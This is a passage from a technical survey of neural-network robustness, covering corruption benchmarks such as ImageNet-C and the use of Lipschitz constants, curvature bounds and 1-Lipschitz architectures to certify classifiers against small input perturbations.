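Dividing by the noise-free error also favours models that were poor to begin with. A classifier that gives both classes a probability of 50% has a Brier score of 0.25. The heart-disease network starts at 0.106, so its error can rise only about 2.4-fold before it does worse than that classifier. Nineteen of its 28 inputs are categorical and never receive noise, which also keeps the relative increase low. The breast-cancer network's error grows fivefold at σ = 1, from 0.020 to about 0.105, but is still no worse than the heart-disease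 network's error without noise.

In further runs, Levene and Harris perturbed each numeric input only with some probability. For breast cancer, perturbing about a quarter of the inputs instead of all of them raised the σ at which error doubled from 0.303 to 0.605. At the same σ, noise on a quarter of the inputs has half the Euclidean length of noise on all of them, so the error doubled at the same typical length. For MNIST, the σ at which error doubled tripled, so Euclidean length can't be the whole explanation.

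### Fog, blur and compression

Gaussian noise is a poor model of fog on a lens or a badly compressed photograph. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) built ImageNet-C to test models on this kind of damage. It applies 15 corruptions to ImageNet photographs: three kinds of noise, four kinds of blur, four weather effects (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and four digital ones (contrast, stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression). Each has five severity levels, which gives 75 versions of the test set. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on these corruptions, since the test is meant to measure how well a model handles damage that wasn't in its training data.

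Some corruptions are harder than others, so the score compares each model with AlexNet, an image network from 2012. Suppose a model's error rates in fog are 30, 35, 40, 50 and 65% at the five levels, and AlexNet's are 60, 68, 75, 85 and 92%. The sums are 220 and 380, so the model's corruption error for fog is 220/380, or 58%. The average of this error over all 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error (mCE). AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and lower is better.

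A model can get a low mCE just by being more accurate in general. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also report a relative mCE, which subtracts each model's error on clean images before comparing it with AlexNet. The two measures led to quite different conclusions in 2019:

| Model | Error on clean images | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100 | 100 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7 | 105.0 |
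| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2 | 80.1 |

ResNet-50 made fewer mistakes than AlexNet on corrupted images, but corruption raised its error rate slightly more than AlexNet's. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness in itself had barely changed between the two. DenseNet-121 was a little worse than ResNet-50 on clean images but better on corrupted ones, so accuracy on clean images doesn't fully determine accuracy on corrupted ones.

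Their second test, ImageNet-P, measures whether the label changes, regardless of whether it is right. Each photograph becomes a sequence of more than 30 frames, most of which differ slightly from the one before. In one type of sequence, for example, the image shifts sideways one pixel at a time. When the image gradually changed scale, a ResNet-18's label changed between consecutive frames 15.6% of the time. A network that does better on the first test doesn't always do better on the second. Adding batch normalisation, a standard training technique, to the network VGG-19 made it more accurate on corrupted images but less stable across frames.

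### Why severity levels are not distances

A plot of accuracy against severity resembles a degradation curve, but its horizontal axis has no unit. Severity levels only rank versions of the same corruption by strength. The steps between levels aren't necessarily equal, and level 3 fog isn't necessarily as large a change as level 3 blur.

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) sets its low, middle and high levels in different units for different corruptions: noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, 0.06 and 0.10, rotation by 5, 15 and 30 degrees, and JPEG quality of 80, 50 and 20. The ℓ2 distance between the old and new pixels would give all of these a common unit, but a slight rotation can change many pixels without making the picture any harder to recognise.

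One study tested vision-language models, which answer questions about images, on 42 graded corruptions and seven on–off changes such as flipping the image. On MMBench, a set of questions that depend heavily on the picture, mild glass blur reduced accuracy by 8.1 percentage points on average. Severe darkening, which looks much worse to a person, reduced it by 1.6 points.

A higher severity level can even cause a smaller loss. For the Qwen3-VL models, glass blur lowered scores by 7.0 points at the low level, 5.6 at the middle and 4.1 at the high. Across all models and graded corruptions, the loss shrank at least once as severity increased in 30.2% of cases on MMBench and 56.1% on MMMU-Pro, a harder benchmark where the image matters less.

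I don't think fixed random seeds show that these reversals reflect true model behaviour, as Saxena and colleagues say they do. The seeds make every corrupted image reproducible, but other questions or noise draws might put the levels in a different order. The MMMU-Pro sample has 532 questions, so one answer changes the score by 0.19 points, and many of the losses are smaller than one point. Some of the 56.1% is probably due to chance. The glass-blur reversal is harder to attribute to chance because the InternVL and Gemma models show it too.

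The severity levels of ImageNet-C have similar problems. *SwordBench* (2026) reports that the accuracy of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, starts to fall visibly at level 3 under Gaussian noise but only at level 4 under shot noise. It leaves out level 5 because the damage often hides the object. The original label may then no longer be a fair answer, as with large values of ε.

### How recent models do

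Researchers still use ImageNet-C regularly. *DINOv3* (2025) reports an mCE of 19.6 for the DINOv3 model, compared with 24.1 for its predecessor DINOv2, 22.7 for PEcore and 30.0 for SigLIP 2. All are far below the 62.2 of ResNeXt-101 in 2019. Better accuracy on clean images can't account for the differences between the new models, since SigLIP 2 is slightly more accurate than DINOv3 on clean images (89.1% against 88.4%) but makes about 50% more mistakes on corrupted ones.

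The comparison with 2019 is rougher because the recent figures come from large pretrained networks with only a final linear layer trained on ImageNet, and from images of at least 448 × 448 pixels. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) also warns that researchers have used slightly different pipelines for the test. I doubt such details explain a drop from 62 to 20, but they could easily account for a point or two.

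Small models still perform poorly on severely corrupted images. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) describes two newer suites, ImageNet-C̄ with ten more corruptions and ImageNet-3DCC with 12 that imitate three-dimensional effects. *Later Is Better* (2026) tested two small vision transformers on both suites at level 5, using methods that speed up the networks by reducing the number of image patches they process. Average accuracy was 47 to 51% on the first suite and 41 to 43% on the second. Accuracy on individual corruptions ranged from about 16% for images with bit errors to more than 60% for one kind of coloured noise.

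An mCE is hard to interpret without knowing its reference model. Saxena and colleagues compute mCE on MMBench using Gemma-3-12B as the reference instead of AlexNet, and Qwen3-VL-30B scores 62.9. This score can't be compared with ResNeXt-101's nearly identical one from 2019, because the tasks and reference models are different. Qwen's error on clean images is also 63% of Gemma's, so its better mCE comes almost entirely from better accuracy on clean images, and very little from robustness.

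### What random draws miss

With a flat decision boundary, as in the 10,000-input example, only the part of the noise that points towards the boundary matters, so we can calculate exactly how much random noise hides. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ on each input, that part is also Gaussian with standard deviation σ, however many inputs there are. The probability that the noise carries an input across a boundary at ℓ2 distance r is therefore

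P(label flips) = Φ(−r/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. With r = 0.5, the label flips 16% of the time at σ = 0.5 and 2.3% of the time at σ = 0.25. At σ = 0.1 it flips about once in 3.5 million draws. On an MNIST-sized image, this noise is more than five times as long as the distance to the boundary, yet a million random draws would probably still miss the problem. An attacker needs one change of length just over 0.5.

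*Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) relates noise robustness to the input's distance r from the boundary, even when the boundary is only nearly flat close to the input. This suggests estimating r from a measured flip rate, which works if the boundary is flat. But if a thin spike of the wrong class reaches almost to the input, random draws will rarely land in it, and the estimate will be far too large.

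Passing a test with small random noise is weaker evidence of robustness than it looks. *Robustness of Deep ReLU Networks to Misclassification of High-Dimensional Data* (Kůrková, 2026) proves lower bounds on a network's robustness to small random perturbations. For almost all inputs, these bounds rise rapidly with the number of input dimensions. Images have many dimensions, so an image classifier should pass such a test almost by default.

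Random noise is the right test when the real disturbance is random. Hendrycks and Dietterich give physical sources for their noise corruptions: Gaussian noise appears in low light, shot noise comes from the discrete nature of light, and bit errors can cause impulse noise. None of these depends on the network's weights, so the noise lines up with the direction the network is most sensitive to only by chance. The worst-case curve would therefore greatly overstate how often the system fails.

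The more often a system runs, the more draws its test needs. If a camera takes 30 frames a second and every frame has the one-in-3.5-million risk above, a wrong label appears about every 32 hours. A test with 1,000 draws would almost certainly find no errors. If N draws produce no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3/N, so 1,000 draws rule out only rates above 0.3%.

The distribution also has to be realistic. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as an average weighted by how often each corruption occurs in the world, but the mCE gives all 15 corruptions equal weight. Someone who knows which camera a system will use can record that camera's noise and sample from it instead. For the medical data sets, repeated measurements of one patient would show how much noise to add. The cancer-death data has no comparable noise to measure, because people don't make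 Gaussian errors when recording the calendar year.

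## What does a Lipschitz constant say about the curve?

Attacks and random draws estimate a degradation curve by running the model many times. A Lipschitz constant bounds the curve without any search, by giving a straight line that the worst-case curve cannot rise above at any input or perturbation size.

### A straight line above the curve

The Lipschitz constant L of a function f is the smallest number for which

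distance between f(x) and f(x′) ≤ L × distance between x and x′

holds for every pair of inputs. Putting x′ = x + δ gives D_x(ε) ≤ Lε for the worst-case curve at every input. If L = 2, a perturbation of size 0.1 can move the output by at most 0.2. The average-case curve stays under the same line.

A classifier's predicted label has no Lipschitz constant because it jumps at the decision boundary, so researchers who call a classifier Lipschitz are referring to its scores. Brau and colleagues note that every feed-forward network built from standard layers has a finite Lipschitz constant, except networks that use attention, as transformers do.

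For a differentiable score on a convex domain, L is the largest gradient length in the domain. A domain is convex if the straight line between any two inputs stays inside it. Without convexity, L can be larger than every gradient. Suppose the inputs are the numbers from 0 to 1 and from 1.1 to 2, and f is 0 on the first interval and 1 on the second. The gradient is zero everywhere, but L = 10 because a step of 0.1 across the gap changes the output by 1.

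L also depends on the norm used to measure the perturbation. The linear score with 10,000 weights of 0.01 has L = 0.01 under ℓ1, L = 1 under ℓ2 and L = 100 under ℓ∞. In each norm, its worst-case curve is exactly the line Lε, but a random ℓ2 perturbation of size ε typically changes the score by only about ε/100.

The same reasoning applies to curves that plot the model's loss (its penalty for error) instead of its output. *Lipschitz Bounds and Provably Robust Training by Laplacian Smoothing* (Krishnan, Al Makdah and Pasqualetti, 2020) shows that the loss can rise no faster than L times the Lipschitz constant of the loss function.

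### The modulus of continuity

Taking the highest of the curves D_x at each ε gives the modulus of continuity:

ω(ε) = the largest value of D_x(ε) over all inputs x in the domain.

Dölz, Multerer and Palma (2026), in *Beyond Lipschitz*, propose ω as a finer measure of robustness than L, because ω describes sensitivity at every scale. L is the largest value of ω(ε)/ε, which is the slope of the lowest line through the origin that stays on or above ω.

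On a convex domain, that line touches ω at its start because ω is subadditive: ω(s + t) ≤ ω(s) + ω(t). If two inputs are a distance s + t apart, a point on the straight line between them splits it into parts of length s and t. The output changes by at most ω(s) over the first part and ω(t) over the second, so it changes by at most ω(s) + ω(t) in total.

Now split a walk of length ε into short steps of length t. It takes at most ε/t + 1 steps, so ω(ε) ≤ (ε/t + 1) ω(t). Dividing both sides by ε + t gives

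ω(t)/t ≥ ω(ε)/(ε + t).

As t shrinks to zero, the right-hand side approaches ω(ε)/ε. The ratio for very small perturbations is therefore at least as large as the ratio for any larger one, and L is the slope of ω at zero. The steepest spot in the whole domain determines L, even if that spot is tiny and far from any real input.

Ignoring a small share of inputs can reduce the influence of such spots. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018) does this with a probabilistic modulus ω_κ(ε), defined so that D_x(ε) exceeds it for at most a share κ of randomly drawn inputs. With κ = 0.05, ω_κ(ε) is the 95% quantile of the worst-case curves at that ε, whereas ω(ε) is their maximum.

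### Different curves with the same L

The function f(x) = 10x and the same function clipped to outputs between 0 and 0.1 both have a Lipschitz constant of L = 10. A perturbation of 0.01 can change either output by 0.1. A perturbation of 1 can change the first output by 10, but the second by only 0.1. The line Lε is therefore exact for the first function at every ε, but 100 times too high for the second at ε = 1.

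Dölz and colleagues give a smooth example, tanh(x) on inputs from −100 to 100. This S-shaped function is common in neural networks. Its steepest slope is 1, so the Lipschitz bound allows the output to change by up to 200 across the domain, but the output never changes by more than 2.

L can also fail in the other direction, by not existing. The slope of √|x| grows without limit near zero, so no finite L works there. Yet the function is well behaved, because √(|x| + |δ|) is at most √|x| + √|δ|. A perturbation of size ε therefore changes the output by at most √ε. This is a Hölder bound, which has the general form

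ω(ε) ≤ C ε^α, with α between 0 and 1.

The Lipschitz bound is the case α = 1. According to Brau and colleagues, Rudolf Lipschitz first wrote the inequality in this general form in an 1864 study of Fourier series.

A Hölder bound with α below 1 allows a sharp response to tiny changes. With the square root, a perturbation of one millionth can move the output by 0.001, a thousand times the size of the perturbation. Some continuous functions satisfy no Hölder bound. Dölz and colleagues give the example 1/(2 − log x) on inputs from 0 to 1, with the value 0 at x = 0. A perturbation of one millionth can move this function's output by 0.063. Its modulus of continuity still falls to zero with ε, but very slowly.

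### Estimating the modulus from data

Dölz and colleagues estimate ω at each distance t by taking the largest output difference among all pairs of data points at most t apart. The method needs only inputs and outputs.

They also apply it to the labels. If a label is a list with a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere, any two different labels are √2 apart, so the labels' curve is zero up to the smallest distance between two inputs of different classes and then jumps to √2. On Iris, a small data set of flower measurements, the curves of well-trained networks were low before that distance and levelled off near √2 after it. A straight line describes such a curve poorly, for the same reason as with the clipped function.

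The estimate can be lower than the true ω but never higher, because a finite set of pairs can miss the worst one. The error is at most 3ω(r) if every possible input lies within r/2 of some data point. This is achievable with one or two input variables, but no data set could fill the space of 784-pixel MNIST images that densely. The estimated curve is zero below the smallest distance between two data points, however the model behaves there. Adversarial perturbations are usually much smaller than the difference between two photographs, so this method is useful for seeing how a network varies across its data but can't replace an attack.

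### Bounds for a single input

Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, define an anchored Lipschitz constant for a single input x, which stays fixed while the other input varies. This constant is the slope of the lowest line through the origin that stays on or above the curve D_x. For tanh at x = 2, it is just under 0.582, compared with a global L of 1.

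Another bound uses the gradient at x and a limit on how quickly the gradient changes. In optimisation, a function is β-smooth if moving a distance t changes its gradient by at most βt. This is a different property from Lipschitz continuity, which limits the gradient itself:

- 10x has L = 10 and β = 0.
- x² has β = 2 but no finite L on the whole number line.
- |x| has L = 1 but no finite β, because its slope jumps from −1 to 1 at zero. ReLU networks generally have such kinks too.

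Let g be the length of the gradient at x. After a distance t along the perturbation, the gradient is at most g + βt long. Adding up the changes from t = 0 to t = ε gives

D_x(ε) ≤ gε + βε²/2.

The first term is how much a linear function with the same gradient would change, and the second allows for curvature. For tanh, a β of about 0.77 is large enough at every input, and the slope at x = 2 is only 0.071. The table compares the exact curve at x = 2 with ω and the three bounds.

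| ε | Exact D_x(ε) | ω(ε) | Gradient bound | Anchored bound | Lε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.49 | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.92 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.73 | 1.81 | 3.68 | 1.75 | 3 |
| 10 | 1.96 | 2.00 | 39.2 | 5.8 | 10 |

For small perturbations, the gradient bound is the tightest of the three because it starts from the slope at x instead of the steepest slope anywhere. Its squared term loosens it as ε grows, and by ε = 3 it is looser than the plain line. All three are valid upper bounds, so one can compute several and keep the lowest at each ε.

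Smoothness also gives a lower bound on how much the output can change, which L doesn't give. A step of size ε along the gradient changes the output by at least gε − βε²/2. A large L doesn't show that the output changes much near x, since the steep region may be somewhere else.

### From a margin to a certified radius

To draw conclusions about labels from L, we also need the margin, which is the gap between the two highest scores. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) was among the first papers to combine the two into a lower limit on the size of a perturbation that can change the network's predicted label.

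Measure both the input change and the change in the list of scores with the same ℓp norm. A perturbation of size ε moves the scores by a list v of length at most Lε. The label can change only if the winning score and some other score close the gap between them, so what matters is the difference between two entries of v. Hölder's inequality (the general version of Cauchy–Schwarz) limits that difference to 2^(1/q) times the length of v, where q is the conjugate of p, defined by 1/p + 1/q = 1. The label therefore cannot change as long as 2^(1/q) Lε is smaller than the margin, which gives

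certified radius = margin / (L × 2^(1/q)).

Under ℓ∞, q is 1 and the factor is 2, because the top score can fall by Lε while the runner-up rises by Lε. Under ℓ1, the factor is 1, because the two changes together can't exceed Lε. Under ℓ2, the factor is √2, so a margin of 0.5 gives a radius of 0.5/1.414 = 0.354 when L = 1 and 0.035 when L = 10.

Judging how robust a label is requires both the margin and L. Multiplying every score by 100 multiplies both by 100, so the certified radius stays the same. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on the same CIFAR-10 photograph. An ordinary ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2, but it fell to zero within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07. A network built to have L = 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24, which corresponds to a margin of only 0.34. Since a margin can shrink at a rate of at most √2 L, the ResNet's L must be at least about 100.

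With two classes and a single score whose sign gives the class, the radius is |f(x)|/L. Suppose any two training examples with different labels are at least c apart. *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (2018) shows that some function with L = 2/c then classifies every training example correctly under all perturbations smaller than c/2. If the closest such pair is exactly c apart, no classifier can guarantee a radius larger than c/2 for both examples, because a boundary has to pass between them. So a limit on L doesn't in principle rule out the best possible robustness on the training set, though training a neural network to find such a function is a separate problem.

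Any upper limit on the curve can replace Lε in this argument. Suppose the clipped function, whose outputs lie between 0 and 0.1, has an output at x that is 0.2 above the threshold between two labels. With L = 10, the certified radius is 0.02. But the output can never move by more than 0.1, so no perturbation changes the label.

### Local constants and curvature

A good classifier tends to have a large global Lipschitz constant L. Hein and Andriushchenko point out in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (2017) that an ideal robust classifier is nearly constant over large regions and changes sharply between them. These sharp changes determine the global L, which also applies to inputs deep inside a flat region.

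They therefore use a local constant, which limits the gradient only within a distance R of the input. They apply it directly to the difference between two scores, so the factor 2^(1/q) disappears. The resulting radius is the margin divided by the local constant, or R if that is smaller, since nothing is known about the function beyond R. Suppose the margin is 0.5 and the score difference has a slope of at most 1 within a distance of 0.2, at most 2 within 0.3 and at most 10 within 1:

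| R | Local constant | Margin / constant | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Each row gives a valid guarantee, so one can keep the largest, 0.25. In Hein and Andriushchenko's experiments, the local constants were up to eight times smaller than the global estimates. For linear classifiers, whose slope is the same everywhere, the radius they guarantee equals the true distance to the decision boundary.

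Local constants don't always help, though. Suppose the score difference starts at 0.5, falls with a slope of 10 over the first 0.04, and then falls with a slope of 1 until it reaches zero. The boundary is 0.14 away, but any region around the input includes the steep part, so the local constant is 10 and the certified radius is only 0.05. *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification* (2023) proves that for networks made of linear pieces, such as ReLU networks, even exact local constants leave some robust inputs without a certificate.

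The gradient bound gives another radius. With g and β now describing the difference between the top two scores in a two-class problem, the label is safe until gε + βε²/2 reaches the margin m. Solving for ε gives the formula that Entesari and colleagues use:

radius = (√(g² + 2βm) − g) / β.

With m = 0.5 and g = 0.2, the radius is 0.82 if β = 1 and 0.30 if β = 10. The Lipschitz radius for the same margin and L = 1 was 0.354, so here the curvature method gives a larger radius only when β is below about 6.9. *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing* (2020) credits Singla and Feizi with showing that, for shallow networks, limiting β instead of L can produce larger radii. Entesari and colleagues extended the approach to deeper networks.

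The lower limit gε − βε²/2 gives an attack certificate, a distance at which a change of label is guaranteed. If m = 0.01, g = 0.2 and β = 1, the label is safe up to 0.045, and a perturbation of 0.059 along the gradient is certain to change it. The true distance to a label change lies between these two values, and computing these bounds requires no search. With m = 0.5, the same g and β give no attack certificate, because the curvature term keeps the lower limit from rising above 0.02, far below m.

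### The certified-accuracy curve

Once L is known, the model computes the margin in a single forward pass, and the margin gives a radius for that input. A set of such radii is enough to draw a curve:

certified accuracy at ε = the share of test inputs that the model labels correctly and whose certified radius is greater than ε.

Under ℓ2 this is the share of correctly labelled inputs with a margin above √2 Lε. The table below shows the five images from the section on attacks, with invented margins and L = 1. The last two columns repeat the true distances and the distances attack A found.

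| Image | Margin | Certified radius | True distance | Attack A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (wrong label) | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 1.13 | 0.80 | 1.5 | 2.2 |

At ε = 0.5 the certified accuracy is 20%, the true robust accuracy is 40% and the accuracy under attack is 60%. The attack curve lies on or above the true curve, as before. The certified curve lies on or below the true curve, because a certified radius can't exceed the true distance, provided L is an upper limit. If the estimate of L is too low, the radii are too large and the certified curve is no longer a guaranteed lower bound.

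*Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks* (Li, Haque and colleagues, 2019) reports one point on each curve for a CIFAR-10 network built to have L = 1. The perturbations had an ℓ2 size of 36/255, or about 0.14, so an image needed a margin above 0.20 to be certified. The network labelled 72.16% of unperturbed images correctly. Its certified accuracy was 58.26%, and its accuracy under a PGD attack was 64.12%. The true accuracy at this perturbation size lies between these two, which leaves about 590 of the 10,000 test images undecided. Some may have an adversarial example that PGD missed, and others may be robust but have too small a margin to be certified.

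*A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (2023) gives two reasons why a certificate can fall short. The computed upper bound on L may be higher than the true L, and even the true L is a worst case that may not apply near the input. A tighter bound on L fixes only the first problem. The gap caused by the second can be large. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) estimated Lipschitz constants within 0.15 of an input to help explain why attacks often need perturbations much larger than the certified radius.

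For a two-class score with L = 1, the certificate is exact if the score falls at a rate of 1 all the way to the nearest point on the boundary, so that the score equals the distance to that point. Brau and colleagues describe networks designed to have this property, called signed distance classifiers, whose certified radius equals the length of the minimum-norm perturbation. For any other network with L = 1, the certificate understates the network's robustness wherever the score changes more slowly than the distance to the boundary.

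## How are Lipschitz constants found or enforced, and how tight are they?

A certified radius is a margin divided by L, so a bound on L that is ten times too high makes every radius ten times too small. Computing L exactly is impractical for large networks. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, credit Virmaux and Scaman with showing that the problem is NP-hard, as complete verification is. Jordan and Dimakis later showed that, if a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is true, no fast algorithm can guarantee a good approximation either. Researchers therefore compute an upper bound on L, estimate L by sampling, or design the network so that they know a bound before training starts.

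### Multiplying the layers

If one layer stretches any change in its input by a factor of at most 2, and the next layer by at most 3, the two together stretch it by at most 6. So multiplying the constants of all the layers gives an upper bound on L. For a linear layer under ℓ2, the constant is the largest singular value of its weight matrix (also called the spectral norm), which is the most the matrix can stretch any vector. ReLU has a constant of 1.

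The product is exact only if the direction that one layer stretches most comes out as the direction that the next layer stretches most. Here is a pair of matrices for which it doesn't:

```
A = | 2  0 |     B = | ½  0 |     BA = | 1  0 |
    | 0  ½ |         | 0  2 |          | 0  1 |
```

A and B each have a largest singular value of 2, so the product is 4. But B is the inverse of A, so the composed map BA leaves every vector unchanged and its L is 1. L is still 1 with a ReLU between them. For ten such pairs in sequence, the product is about a million while L is still 1, so the radii certified from the product are about a million times too small.

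Virmaux and Scaman estimated that if the most-stretched directions of neighbouring layers were unrelated, L would be about 1/π^(K−1) times the product for a network with K layers. With five layers, the product would then be about 97 times too high. Luo and colleagues caution that these directions are not independent in real networks. Virmaux and Scaman's SeqLip method therefore measures how well neighbouring layers line up and corrects the product.

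Power iteration, the usual way to estimate a matrix's largest singular value, multiplies a random vector by the matrix and then by its transpose, rescales it to length 1, and repeats. The vector turns towards the direction the matrix stretches most. As Brau and colleagues point out, the estimate approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes L too small and the certified radius too large. For a matrix with 1 and 0.9 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, a starting vector halfway between the axes gives a first estimate of 0.951 instead of 1. A radius based on that estimate is 5% too large, and the certificate may be false. Other methods, such as Gram iteration, avoid this problem by approaching the true value from above.

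### Tighter bounds at a higher price

Huster, Chiang and Chadha use the absolute value as an example in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*. A network can compute |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The first layer maps x to (x, −x), which stretches distances by √2 under ℓ2. The second layer adds two numbers, which can stretch distances by √2 again. The product of the two layers' constants is therefore 2, although the Lipschitz constant of |x| is 1.

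Fazlyab and colleagues' method LipSDP gets a better bound by considering all layers together. It uses the fact that a ReLU's slope between any two points is between 0 and 1. So if a unit's input changes by z and its output by a, then a(z − a) ≥ 0. LipSDP finds the smallest t for which these inequalities, one per unit, imply that the squared output change is at most t times the squared input change. L is then at most √t. Finding t is a semidefinite program, a type of optimisation problem over matrices that standard solvers can handle.

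For |x|, suppose x changes by d and the outputs of the two units change by a and b. The inequalities are a(d − a) ≥ 0 and b(−d − b) ≥ 0, and some algebra gives

d² − (a + b)² = 2a(d − a) + 2b(−d − b) + (d − a + b)².

No term on the right can be negative, so the output change a + b is at most d. This proves L ≤ 1, and the bound is exact.

The method can still overstate L. The network ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) computes x itself, so L = 1 again. But the inequalities allow a = d and b = −d at the same time, as if both units responded fully to the same change. The output would then change by 2d, so the method can't prove a bound below 2.

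| Network | True L | Layer product | Semidefinite bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then ReLU, then B | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The main drawback of the semidefinite program is the amount of computation it needs. Its matrix has a row and a column for every input and every hidden unit, so a network with 10,000 hidden units needs a matrix with more than 100 million entries. Jordan and Dimakis's method, LipMIP, finds L exactly for ReLU networks under ℓ1 and ℓ∞ by treating each unit's on-off state as a variable in an integer program. Luo and colleagues describe both methods as needing considerably more computation than the alternatives.

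### Estimating L from sampled gradients

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, proposed a score called CLEVER that takes much less computation. It estimates the local Lipschitz constant by drawing random points near an image and computing the length of the gradient of the gap between two class scores at each point. The largest gradient length in a sample usually falls short of the true maximum, so the method records the largest from each of many batches and fits a reverse Weibull distribution to these maxima. The highest possible value of the fitted distribution, its endpoint, is the estimate of the local constant. If the batch maxima lie between 1.6 and 1.9 and the fitted endpoint is 2, dividing a margin of 0.5 by 2 gives a score of 0.25.

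CLEVER works on networks large enough for ImageNet and doesn't depend on any particular attack. In Weng and colleagues' experiments, its scores were consistent with the distances that strong attacks found.

Goodfellow (2018) objected in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* that an estimate of a lower bound is not a lower bound. Suppose a fragile network first rounds every pixel to one of 256 levels. Its output is now constant between the rounding thresholds, so the gradient is zero at randomly sampled points and CLEVER rates the network as extremely robust. An attacker can still change the label by pushing pixels across the thresholds.

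This rounded network has no finite L, and CLEVER is meant only for networks that have one. Goodfellow therefore replaced the jumps with very steep ramps, which make L finite but huge. If the ramps take up one-billionth of each step, the chance that even one pixel in 1,000 random MNIST-sized images falls on a ramp is less than 0.1%. Rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic can have a similar effect, and a user who gets a good score cannot tell whether this has happened.

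*On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) answers that CLEVER uses raw scores, which don't saturate the way probabilities do, and that its many random samples are likely to reach beyond a small region with masked gradients. It treats layers without a usable gradient, such as rounding, as a separate case. These measures make failure less likely in practice, but the estimate is still not a guarantee. CLEVER is therefore useful for comparing ordinary networks, but not for certifying their robustness.

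In *Estimating Neural Network Robustness via Lipschitz Constant and Architecture Sensitivity*, Abuduweili and Liu (2024) estimate the Lipschitz constant L using only the network's width, depth and the spread of its weights. They treat the gradients as random matrices, whose largest singular values follow known formulas. They estimate that wider networks have a smaller L, but warn that the formula may be inaccurate after training.

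### Networks built to have L = 1

The alternative is to make every layer 1-Lipschitz, meaning that a layer's output never changes by more than its input does. The product of the layers' constants is then at most 1, however deep the network is.

Spectral normalisation divides each weight matrix by its largest singular value, so that the largest singular value becomes 1. This guarantees the bound but doesn't make it tight. Normalising A and B from the earlier example halves both, and the composed map then shrinks every vector to a quarter of its length. Its true L is 0.25, so a certificate that uses L = 1 gives a quarter of the radius that the true L would give. Ten such pairs in sequence would shrink every vector to about a millionth of its length.

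Orthogonal matrices avoid this shrinkage. All their singular values are 1, so they rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length, and so does any product of them. Brau and colleagues sort the ways of getting such matrices by where the constraint enters:

- **In the loss.** Parseval networks add a penalty that grows as a weight matrix W moves away from WᵀW = I, the condition for being orthogonal. This gets W close to orthogonal but doesn't guarantee it.
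- **In the layer.** Training adjusts an unrestricted matrix θ, and the layer uses a function of θ that is always orthogonal. One choice is the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ. For a 2-by-2 matrix, this gives a rotation whose angle is the difference between the two off-diagonal entries.
- **In the optimiser.** Training starts from an orthogonal matrix, and each update multiplies it by a small rotation instead of adding a correction, so the matrix stays orthogonal.

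The activation function also matters. ReLU is 1-Lipschitz, but a unit that is off passes on no change, so changes shrink as they move through the network. GroupSort instead divides a layer's values into small groups and sorts each group. With groups of two, it turns (3, 5) into (5, 3) and leaves (5, 3) unchanged. Sorting only rearranges the values, so it preserves the vector's norm.

A network with L = 1 can still have useless certificates if its margins are tiny, so the training loss has to encourage large margins directly. One common loss subtracts an offset (about 0.20 for an ℓ2 radius of 36/255) from the correct class's score during training, so the loss is low only if that score exceeds the others by at least the offset. The loss used for BRONet, a 2025 network, also puts less weight on images that already have large margins, which leaves more of the network's capacity for the others.

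More training data also helps. Brau and colleagues report that adding images made by diffusion models raises certified accuracy by up to 8 percentage points. They also cite Prach and Lampert's finding that doubling the training set adds about 5 points on CIFAR-10.

### How much accuracy these networks certify

In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained the largest networks of this kind so far, with up to 2 billion parameters. Their optimiser keeps the weight matrices orthogonal. The network replaces convolutions with one-pixel shifts of some channels, because a small filter on a single channel preserves all distances only if it just shifts the image, flips its sign, or both. The table compares LipNeXt with BRONet. All figures are percentages of test images, and ε is measured in the ℓ2 norm.

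| Data set | Network | Accuracy without perturbation | Certified, ε = 36/255 | Certified, ε = 72/255 | Certified, ε = 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet (2025) | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt (2026) | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | BRONet (2025) | 61.6 | 49.1 | 37.7 | 27.2 |
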